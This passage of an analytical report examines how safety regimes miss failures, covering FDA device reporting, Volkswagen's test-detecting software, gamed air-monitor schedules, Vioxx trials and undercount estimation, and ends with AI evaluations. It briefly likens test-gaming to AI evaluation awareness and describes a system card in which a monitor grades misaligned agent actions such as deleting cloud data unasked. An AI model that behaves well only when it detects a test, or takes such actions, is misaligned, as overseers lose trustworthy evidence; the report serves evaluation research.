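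Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions for "well-known" events. Surgical staplers were exempted early because they malfunctioned so often. A stapler cuts and seals tissue, and if it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. In 2016 the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the channel for exempted events received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would therefore have found fewer than one in 100 of that year's reports.

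After seeing a stapler lock during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Few people knew where the missing reports were. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

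Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone through the programme since 2016. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old data. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counts 5.7 million incidents over two decades. Blood glucose meters and dental implants account for 4.5 million of them, which supports the FDA's claim that most reports concerned familiar faults in common devices. Staplers account for about 66,000, just over 1%. A dangerous device can therefore contribute thousands of reports and still be a small part of the total.

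The sorting also failed at times. Kaiser Health News found 176 deaths in the data. An exception for certain old heart valves covered about two thirds of them, but the other 59 should not have been there, and companies appeared to have corrected only eight of those. The FDA said that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of the reports. That figure is correct but irrelevant, because the rules were specifically meant to keep deaths in public view.

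The FDA received all these reports and says it reviewed them, so the failures were hidden from doctors and outside experts rather than from the regulator. It is less clear whether the reviews led to enough action. The FDA had received stapler reports through the programme since its early years, but did not begin a review of stapler safety until shortly after the news story. It later put staplers in a higher-risk class. Public pressure may partly explain these steps, but outside scrutiny would probably have added something earlier.

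The public count can also rise when a reporting exemption ends, much as it did with wider testing in Toronto. Medtronic, a large device maker, reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended.

A successor programme still allows summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries. About 87% of device types are eligible. Shuren says the summaries appear in MAUDE. A summary of 156 events is one entry that notes the number of events, so a reader has to add up those numbers rather than count entries.

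### When is a high threshold justified?

Kessler's reviewers could not have read every report. A team of 15 would have had less than four minutes for each of the 481,000 summary reports that companies filed in 2017. Companies also have to spend time preparing reports. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes an engineer, two managers and a lawyer about two hours in total.

These costs justify a high threshold only if the excluded events reveal little about serious failures and someone still counts them. A glucose meter that arrives with a broken screen probably reveals little, and a quarterly total would show whether the problem was growing. Stapler misfires reveal more, because the same misfire may be a nuisance in one operation and fatal in another, depending on which vessel the surgeon is cutting. Reports of a well-known fault can be shorter, but someone should still track how often it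 occurs.

The case is weaker for crash reports than it was for medical devices. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year under the current order, about a fiftieth of what the FDA's summary channel received in 2017, though the workload also depends on how many people NHTSA has to read them. For minor collisions, it could ask for a monthly total and the miles driven instead of individual reports. That would take far less work and show whether such crashes were becoming more frequent. NHTSA has rejected routine mileage reporting for now, saying the order is an early-warning system and not a way to compare companies. But an early-warning system also needs a rate, since the fleet is growing. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and could then reconsider both mileage reporting and the missing tow-aways.

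## How can a test be passed by something that fails in use?

More tests and mandatory reports help only if the test can detect the failure. The BSE test could not detect infection for most of an infected cow's life, and veterinary planners knew this. The danger is greater when a test looks sound and gives consistent results, because nobody has a reason to doubt it.

Something that fails in use can pass a test if the test's conditions differ from those of real use, if the tested party knows when the test is happening, or if the test measures a stand-in for the harm. These faults often occur together, and repeating the same test fixes none of them.

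### The diesels that passed in the laboratory

To certify a car model in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds called the FTP-75 cycle and measures the exhaust. The regulated pollutants include nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel vehicles and drove them around California. Their client was the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, ICCT hoped to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible. The project was small, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

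*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) also gives results from the certification laboratory of California's air regulator for two of the vehicles. The table shows average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, for which the legal limit was 0.043.

| Where the vehicle ran | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
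| Laboratory, FTP-75 cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | no test |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Rural hills | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | no test |
| San Francisco streets | no test | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Vehicles A and B passed the laboratory test easily. On the road, A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and B 5 to 20 times. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

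The measurements are hard to attribute to vehicle faults, instrument error or starting conditions. None of the vehicles showed a fault code. When the engineers ran the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment on Vehicle B, it read slightly low for NOx, at 0.015 against 0.018. The road trips also began with a warm engine, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when the exhaust treatment barely works, so the road results should have looked better than the laboratory ones.

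Thompson and colleagues still did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested technical causes for Vehicle B's results, such as an undersized catalyst, and confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. Their caution was reasonable, because different conditions can produce a large gap without cheating. Vehicle C, for example, met or nearly met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much in the hills.

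The explanation for A and B came in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted its cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The software detected an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

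### Why a larger sample cannot repair a biased one

More laboratory tests would not have caught Volkswagen. The chance of finding nothing in n tests is (1 − p·Se)^n. The cars ran clean on the FTP-75 cycle, so the chance that a laboratory test would detect their excess road emissions, Se, was zero. The chance of finding nothing was therefore 1 for any n.

The same point holds for an average. If n independent tests estimate some quantity, then

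expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

where σ is the spread of single results and bias is the difference between what the test measures on average and the true value in use. More tests shrink only the second term. For Vehicle A, the laboratory results had a spread of 0.006 g/km around an average of 0.022. Two tests leave a random error of about 0.004, and 200 tests would cut it to 0.0004. But the average over the four road routes was about 1.15, so the bias was about 1.1 g/km, however many times the laboratory ran the cycle. With 200 tests, a regulator would have been far more confident in a figure that was about 50 times too low.

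Small samples and biased samples therefore need different remedies. When a regime has run too few tests, its results vary widely, and the rule of three gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate it may have missed. Biased tests can produce results that agree closely, but the bound then applies only to the test conditions. After 3,000 laboratory runs without a failure, a regulator could say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one laboratory run in 1,000, but could not infer from this how often it fails on the road.

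A single trip on any of the four road routes would have exposed Vehicle A, but the choice of road still matters. On a longer trip between California and Washington State, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches with cruise control on. A different laboratory cycle would have helped only a little. On the US06 cycle, which involves faster and harder driving, Vehicle A exceeded the limit by 58% and Vehicle B was far below it.

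### Air monitors that run one day in six

A tested party can recognise a test without software if the regulator publishes the timetable. EPA sets limits on airborne particles for every American county. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for highways. Many monitoring sites collect particles on filters, which takes manual work, so EPA lets some of them run only every sixth day. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. EPA publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins.

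Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to check what happened on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth.

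Ordinary causes are unlikely to produce this pattern. A six-day cycle lands on each day of the week equally often, and the weather does not follow EPA's calendar. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one:

- Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap.
- More than 800 sites that measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no legal limit to meet, showed none either.
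- Around sites that closed (490 cases), a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure, although the calendar continued.

After these closures, pollution rose on former monitoring days and barely changed on other days. This suggests that people had been reducing emissions on monitored days, not just shifting them to other days.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. There was no gap when the county's air had recently been clean. If pollution at ground level changes in the same proportion, a monitor that runs only on the sixth day reads about 5.5% below the true average in the high-pollution case. A true level of 15.5 would appear as 14.6, just within the limit. This conversion is rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment, while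 the legal limit applies to a three-year average.

It is less clear who was responsible. When local governments expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found these warnings about 10% more likely on monitored days, but the difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers usually run well below capacity and can shift production between days, though Zou did not observe any factory doing so.

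Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. This is probably because keeping emissions down every third day costs more than doing it every sixth, rather than because a larger sample corrected the bias. Even so, Zou found a significant gap around three-day sites that were far from any daily monitor. A random schedule would address the problem more directly, but filter crews need notice, and local governments might pass the dates on to polluters. Continuous monitors avoid the problem because they leave no days unmonitored.

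### The painkiller trials that counted stomach bleeds

The harms of the arthritis painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) escaped notice even though a drug can't recognise that it is being tested. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that more than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004. Merck, its maker, withdrew it after a trial called APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients, none of whom had a history of cardiovascular disease. The paper extrapolates this to a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That estimate applies the trial's rate to all 80 million users, although many probably took the drug for a shorter time and many had worse heart health than the trial's patients.

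The early trials of Vioxx mostly excluded people with heart problems. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* (Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 14 reports available before Australia began to subsidise the drug in February 2001. Depending on the trial, the exclusions covered severe angina, heart failure, high blood pressure, a recent heart attack or a recent stroke. Yet among nearly 59,000 patients over 65 in Western Australia who took arthritis drugs in 2000, 69% also took drugs for heart or vascular disease, as did 67% of those who received Vioxx in 2003 and 2004. Not all of these patients would have been excluded from the trials, but the trials provided little evidence about a large share of the people who would use the drug.

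The trials also measured a stand-in for safety. Older painkillers can damage the stomach, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in over 8,000 patients, looking mainly at stomach and bowel problems. Vioxx did better, but that result didn't establish that it was safe overall. Whitstock and colleagues note that most of the trials they reviewed did little to adjudicate heart problems, meaning that experts did not systematically decide which events counted.

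VIGOR recorded a large difference in heart attacks between its treatment groups. Editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, give the figures in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted for the 2000 article | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| With three omitted cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |

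At least two of the trial's authors knew about the three other heart attacks before they revised the article. The omission was serious, but 17 heart attacks against 4 would already have given readers good reason to worry. The article gave only percentages and, as *Reporting bias in medical research* notes, attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen on the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. For naproxen alone to explain a ratio of 5, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks.

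The corrected figures also show how much the choice of patients mattered. Some patients in VIGOR had a heart risk high enough that doctors would normally prescribe aspirin. They accounted for only 105 of the 2,698 patient-years on Vioxx, about 4%, but 8 of the 20 heart attacks. Their heart attack rate was about 16 times that of the other Vioxx patients, although this multiple is very uncertain because it is based on only eight cases. A trial that excludes such people loses a large share of the events that could reveal the harm.

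A later pooled analysis, summarised in *Tips from Other Journals*, counted 52 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups. It found no significant protective effect of naproxen. It also contradicted the claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months, because the risk was present in short trials too. So trial length was probably not the main reason that the harm stayed hidden, although each small trial had too few heart attacks to establish the risk on its own. Pooling the trials solved that problem, but the combined data still lacked the heart patients whom the trials had excluded.

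Trial length can matter more in other cases. The published article on celecoxib, a similar painkiller, reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the researchers already had the full 12-month results, which showed no advantage over the older drugs. Trials that wait for the real outcome need many patients and long follow-up, so researchers are tempted to cut them short or to measure a substitute, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. *Getting It Right* describes pressure to use these substitutes, called surrogate end points, for this reason.

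Doctors' reports were unlikely to fill these gaps once Vioxx was on sale. A rare liver failure in a young patient makes a doctor suspect the drug, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old usually does not.

### Signs that an outsider can check

An outsider can often spot these faults without access to the tested party's records. One sign is a test schedule that the tested party can predict. The outsider can check for this problem by finding a separate measurement that covers the times between tests, as Zou did with the satellite.

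A system can also pass a test and fail in use when the only test is a fixed, published procedure. Publishing the procedure lets laboratories compare results and companies know what they have to achieve, but it also lets a company design for that procedure alone, knowingly or not. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it might add further tests to look for similar software.

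The most informative check is to vary the test conditions and see whether the results change. ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars under varied conditions, including 1,400 by government authorities, and compared the results with what it would expect from an engine working normally. It found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. ICCT takes this as a sign of likely defeat devices (equipment that weakens emission controls outside the test), but the finding depends on where it set the threshold for "suspicious".

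A changed result alone does not show which fault is present, since cold weather or a steep hill can raise emissions even in a car that is not rigged to pass the test. An investigator can check whether the test is being recognized by changing something that matters only to a party that knows about it. EPA's monitoring calendar, for example, has no physical effect on the air, so a difference between monitored and unmonitored days points to people responding to the monitor. The same logic applies to evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested.

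Missing data can also be a warning sign when the tested party decides when the instrument runs. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American air monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Random failures would not be more common on days with pollution alerts.

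An outsider can compare the people a trial excluded with the people who will use the product. Whitstock and colleagues did this for Vioxx years after its withdrawal, but the trial reports and prescription records they used already existed before Australia subsidised the drug.

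## How do researchers find out that failures are being missed?

Researchers need information from outside a regime to estimate how many failures it misses, like the prescription records in the Vioxx case. They get it by comparing lists of failures, searching harder, planting failures, surveying people anonymously, or looking for patterns that complete reporting would not produce.

### Comparing two lists

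Suppose two lists record road accidents in the same town. One has 60 accidents, the other has 50, and 20 appear on both. The shorter list therefore caught 20 of the 60 accidents on the longer one, or a third. If the lists are independent, it also caught about a third of all accidents, so its 50 accidents imply a total of 150. In general,

N = ab/m

where a and b are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both. Together the lists hold 90 different accidents, so 60 are on neither. The method, capture–recapture, comes partly from wildlife biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

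Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, applied it to work injuries and illnesses in Michigan. The official figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of a sample of employers. For cases with more than seven days off work, Rosenman and colleagues matched people in the survey with people in the state's records of workers' compensation insurance claims. The table gives yearly averages for 1999 to 2001, weighted to represent all employers the survey covers.

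| | In compensation records | Not in compensation records |
|---|---|---|
| In the employer survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
| Not in the survey | 48,579 | 15,654 (estimated) |

The survey included 30,800 of the 79,379 cases that appeared on at least one list, so it missed 61% of them. Counting the estimated 15,654 cases that appeared on no list, it missed 68%.

The 61% is firmer than the 68% because it doesn't depend on the formula. It does depend on matching people correctly, and Rosenman and colleagues counted doubtful matches as matches, which makes the survey look more complete. The 68% depends heavily on how one applies the formula. Rosenman and colleagues estimated the unseen cases separately by type of injury and by workplace, then added up the estimates. Applying the formula to the totals in the table instead would give about 61,000 unseen cases, nearly four times as many.

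Their headline estimate is weaker still. They put the true number of work injuries and illnesses in Michigan at about 869,000 a year, three times the official 282,000. This assumes that the survey misses minor cases as often as it misses cases with more than a week off work. When they compared all cases company by company, using five sets of records, the survey included 74%. That is probably too high, because without names they had to assume that reports from the same company were about the same people. The company comparison did find about 39,000 cases a year at companies that had reported none in the survey.

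The formula's main assumption is that the lists are independent, but lists of failures rarely are. Suppose the town really had 150 accidents, but the worst ones tend to appear on both lists, so that 30 are shared instead of 20. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The lists hold 80 different accidents, so 20 seem to be missing when the real number is 70.

Boden, in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, explains why this is likely for work injuries. The same person may handle a company's survey form and its insurance claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either list. Boden allowed for this with an odds ratio (OR), which compares the odds that a case is in the survey if it is in the compensation records with the odds if it is not. Then

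cases on neither list = OR × (only on first × only on second) / on both

In the original town example, 40 accidents are only on the first list, 30 are only on the second and 20 are on both. The estimated number on neither list is 60 if the lists are independent (an odds ratio of 1) and 180 if the odds ratio is 3.

Boden used two lists of injuries to estimate what share of California injuries with at least four days off work the employer survey caught in 2007 and 2008. The estimate was 42% to 49% if the lists were independent, meaning that an injury on one list was no more or less likely to be on the other. It fell to 33% to 40% if being on one list tripled the odds of being on the other, and to about a third if it multiplied them by five. The true odds ratio can't be determined from two lists alone, so these estimates depend on assumed values. Boden suggests interviewing workers to find injuries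 that were never reported to an employer.

Other errors make N too high. If a clerk writes "Bob" on one list and "Robert" on the other, a researcher may count one person as two, which shrinks the overlap. Boden tested the effect of such errors by raising the number of matches by 10%, which changed the survey's share by less than two percentage points.

The estimate is less reliable when the overlap is small. *Validity of a Surveillance System for Childhood Injuries* compared lists of 3 and 61 injuries from rural Tamil Nadu. Two injuries appeared on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 91. The estimate would have been 183 with one match fewer and 61 with one more.

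The method worked well for deaths at work in Norway. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, estimates from two lists agreed with the number of deaths found in four registers. Deaths are an easy case because they usually leave records in several places. The method would be less reliable for two collections of AI incidents that both relied on news stories, since they would share most of their cases and so look nearly complete.

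### Searching harder

A researcher can also search one hospital or district thoroughly, then count how many of the failures had reached the ordinary reporting system. European countries found their first native BSE cases by testing more actively, and Zou similarly used a satellite to check air monitors.

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared intensive searches for drug side effects with voluntary reports. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, the share reported fell from 18% to 2%, so the actual number of side effects would be about 6 to 50 times the number reported.

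Serious side effects were reported only somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious side effects. A doctor can recognise and treat a severe reaction without telling anyone outside the hospital.

Reporting rates vary from place to place, so no single multiplier can estimate the true number of cases from the number reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

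This method assumes that the search finds nearly everything and counts the same events that the reporting system asks for. If the search misses cases, the researcher will underestimate under-reporting. If it includes rashes that the drug didn't cause, or trivial reactions that nobody needs to report, the estimate will be too high. Staff who know that researchers are watching may also report more than usual.

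Even if the 94% figure is correct, regulators don't necessarily overlook 94% of dangerous drugs. A few reports of an unusual reaction can be enough to start an investigation, while thousands of missing reports about a known mild reaction may change nothing. Hazell and Shakir called for research on how under-reporting affects public health decisions.

### Planting failures

When testers create the failures themselves, they know how many there are. Sensitivity is then simply the number caught divided by the number planted.

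In 2015 news broke that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry weapons and mock explosives through airport checkpoints. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The screeners caught 3 of 70, or about 4%. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

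That range assumes that the tests were independent. CBS 58 reported that they took place at dozens of airports, but The Washington Times (2015) described a round of tests by the department's inspector general at eight airports. If these were the same tests, results from the same airport probably resemble each other and the true range is wider. Even so, only a very strong resemblance would make the results consistent with good screening.

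Planted failures must also be about as hard to detect as real ones. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of TSA, told Congress that the agency's testers knew its procedures and could hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could match, according to Good Morning America. If that was also true of the later tests, screeners would catch more than 4% of real attempts. But at least one test was not subtle. A tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back (Fortune, 2015).

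TSA replied that the tests had covered only one segment of its security and that "the system as a whole remains effective", in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*. The first point is fair, since police or intelligence services may stop an attacker before the checkpoint. But the tests measured only the checkpoint, so they can't show that the whole system is effective. Years without an attack would not prove it either, because perhaps few people try to carry bombs onto aircraft.

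Repeated tests are better evidence than one bad result. In *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), John Roth, the department's inspector general, counted eight covert testing audits since 2004. In earlier testimony, Roth (2015) called the latest results "not, however, unexpected". Tests in 2014 had shown that checked baggage screening was no better than in 2009, although TSA had invested more than $550 million in the meantime.

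Failure rates from different rounds of undercover testing are comparable only if the tests were equally difficult. After another round in 2017, an unnamed source put the failure rate at around 80%, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. Screeners may have improved since 2015, or the testers may have hidden the test items less well.

### Asking people anonymously

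Some failures are known only to people who have a reason to hide them. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of elite German athletes in which 0.2% admitted doping when researchers asked directly. When the survey kept individual answers untraceable, the estimate was 6.8%.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) describes a design of this kind, which Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used at the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no, so they could not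 tell which question an athlete had answered.

About a third of athletes should get the harmless question, and half of those should say yes. So

share who say yes = 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × share who doped

If 46% say yes, the share who doped is (0.46 − 0.17) / 0.67, or about 44%.

At the same events, athletes also took a survey in another format, which Petróczi had helped to invent. It asked them to count how many of five statements were true, four about birthdays and one about doping. The table compares the results, including those for a control question on food supplements. The test results come from the University of Tübingen.

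| Measure | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games | Supplements, Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive doping tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | not tested |
| Two-question survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Counting survey, as Petróczi and colleagues analyse it | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Counting survey, as Ulrich and colleagues analyse it | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% | at least 55.3% |

The counting survey clearly went wrong. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so the average count should be 2 plus the share of athletes who doped. The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95, which would make that share negative. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes picked a low number at random. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) assumed instead that athletes lost count or left out true statements. Both models fit the answers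 about equally well overall, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

Petróczi and colleagues also criticise the two-question survey. An athlete can avoid the doping question by thinking of someone born early in a month. This pulls the estimate towards 50%, because if every athlete did it, half would say yes and the formula would return 50% however many had doped. But if dopers and others avoid the question equally, nearly four in five of the athletes who should have answered it would have had to avoid it to turn a true rate of 21% into 44%, and avoidance alone cannot produce 57%.

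Another possible fault is that some countries record unknown birthdays as 1 January. An athlete who thinks of someone with that recorded birthday gets the harmless question and answers yes. This could explain the whole gap only if more than a fifth of athletes at the World Championships, and about two fifths at the Pan-Arab Games, had thought of such a person. Those shares seem too high, but the two faults together could explain part of the gap.

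Other evidence also suggests that the two-question survey gives estimates that are too high. In a British study that Petróczi and colleagues cite, it estimated that 55% of club-level athletes doped, while the counting survey estimated 13%. It is hard to believe that club athletes dope more than competitors at a World Championships. But the counting survey's estimate of 8.6% for supplement use is far too low. Other studies find that about 70% of elite athletes use supplements, and about 37% of 653 athletes who went through doping control listed supplements they had taken in just the previous three days.

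At the World Championships, the tests probably missed most doping whichever survey is used. The lower estimate ranges from 9.7% to 32.7%, and even 9.7% is far above the 0.5% of tests that were positive. At the Pan-Arab Games, the range for the lower estimate starts at 1.8%, below the 3.6% of tests that were positive, so the same conclusion there depends on which survey is used. Neither comparison gives the sensitivity of a single test, because the surveys asked about a whole year and a test covers only what is detectable that day.

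### Patterns in the reports

Sometimes the reports contain a clue. If a rule applies above a threshold, values just below it may be suspiciously common, a pattern called bunching. For example, if a company must report crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, an investigator who gets all its damage estimates may find suspiciously many just under $1,000.

| Estimated damage | Crashes recorded | Crashes expected from a smooth trend |
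|---|---|---|
| $700–800 | 120 | 120 |
| $800–900 | 110 | 110 |
| $900–1,000 | 140 | 100 |
| $1,000–1,100 | 50 | 90 |
| $1,100–1,200 | 80 | 80 |

About 40 crashes seem to have moved from just above the threshold to just below it. The method assumes that the numbers would change smoothly without the threshold. People also favor round numbers, which can produce a bump at $1,000, so the investigator should check for similar bumps at $900 or $1,100 and compare the estimates with repair bills. Where a limit applies to the harm itself, as with pollution, bunching just below it may only mean that companies complied with the law.

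Researchers can also compare the rate of events that are easy to hide with the rate of events that are not. Boden cites a study by Mendeloff and Burns, which found that American states with low rates of non-fatal work injury tend to have high rates of fatal injury, and vice versa. Deaths are hard to leave out of the records, so some states with low non-fatal rates may leave more non-fatal injuries out of their records. But those states may also have more jobs with a high risk of death, such as logging, so a fair comparison has to be within the same industry.

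Airline data show how easy it is to read too much into such a pattern. Slides by Barnett (1997) compare reported events at major US airlines with the risk of death per passenger from 1990 to early 1996. The correlations were all negative, meaning that airlines with more reported events tended to have a lower risk of death.

| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
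| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Chance is a better explanation for the negative correlation than careful airlines reporting more. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) puts the risk of dying in a crash at one in 7 million per US domestic jet flight, so a passenger who took one flight a day would go about 19,000 years before dying in one. Over six years, an airline's death risk therefore depends on whether it had one or two crashes or none. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. If careful airlines reporting more were the cause, the negative correlation should be strongest for minor incidents, which are the easiest to leave out, and weakest for serious accidents, but the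 figures show the opposite pattern.

Barnett's figures are not evidence that any airline hid incidents, but they are still a good reason not to rank airlines by reported incidents. His slides also show that accidents and incidents per flight doubled in the United States between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

### Grading the evidence

Many large estimates of under-detection come from comparing different things. Boden had to decide whether to include compensation claims for permanent disability that had no record of time off work, because the survey covers only injuries with time off. Leaving them out raised the survey's share by about five percentage points. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* covers studies with time frames from three months to an entire career. A nurse who failed to report a needle injury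 15 years ago would count as an under-reporter in some of these studies but not in others.

Over-reporting can hide under-reporting when researchers compare only totals. From 2016 to 2018, Michigan employers reported 1,517 injured workers as hospitalised, about 68% of the 2,238 that hospitals reported. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* matches the names in the two sets of reports. Of the employers' reports, 257 were for cases that should not have been included, such as heart attacks and visits without an overnight stay. Only 611 of the hospitals' 2,238 patients appeared in the remaining employer reports, so employers had reported 27% of those patients.

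Publicity can also lead researchers to overestimate how many failures were missed. A news story may prompt people to report old events, report the same event twice, or blame a product for harm that had another cause. If reports triple after the story, that doesn't mean the reporting regime had been missing two thirds of cases. Researchers can check the increase by removing duplicates, sorting reports by the date of the event, and investigating a random sample.

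Famous cases are also a poor guide to what is typical. Volkswagen and Vioxx became notorious because the failures were so large, so they show what can happen but not how often. The same selection occurs among estimates. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, note that studies put the undercount in the US employer survey between 20% and 70%, so Rosenman and colleagues' 68% is near the top. Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher estimate must be closer to the truth. Even when people are hiding something, a faulty survey can err in either direction.

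Someone who claims that a regime misses failures should therefore state which failures, where and when, and use the same definition for both counts being compared. They need evidence of those failures from outside the regime, and a range that covers their doubtful assumptions. In Boden's study, the sampling error was only about 1%, but raising the odds ratio from 1 to 3 changed the survey's share by nine percentage points. By these standards, Rosenman and colleagues have good evidence that the survey missed about 61% of the known Michigan cases with more than a week off work, but not that the state had three times as many injuries and illnesses as the official figures showed.

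## Can today's AI evaluations find rare and serious failures?

Published tests of leading AI models can find a failure that occurs once in a few hundred or a few thousand runs, if someone has thought of the right scenario. Rarer failures can still happen every day in a product with millions of users. Measured failure rates also depend so heavily on test conditions that two tests can rank the same two models in opposite order.

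### What the sample sizes can detect

AI developers describe their tests in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, which the company released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the largest safety test in it, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' sessions with Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then graded the turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user or developer wants. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

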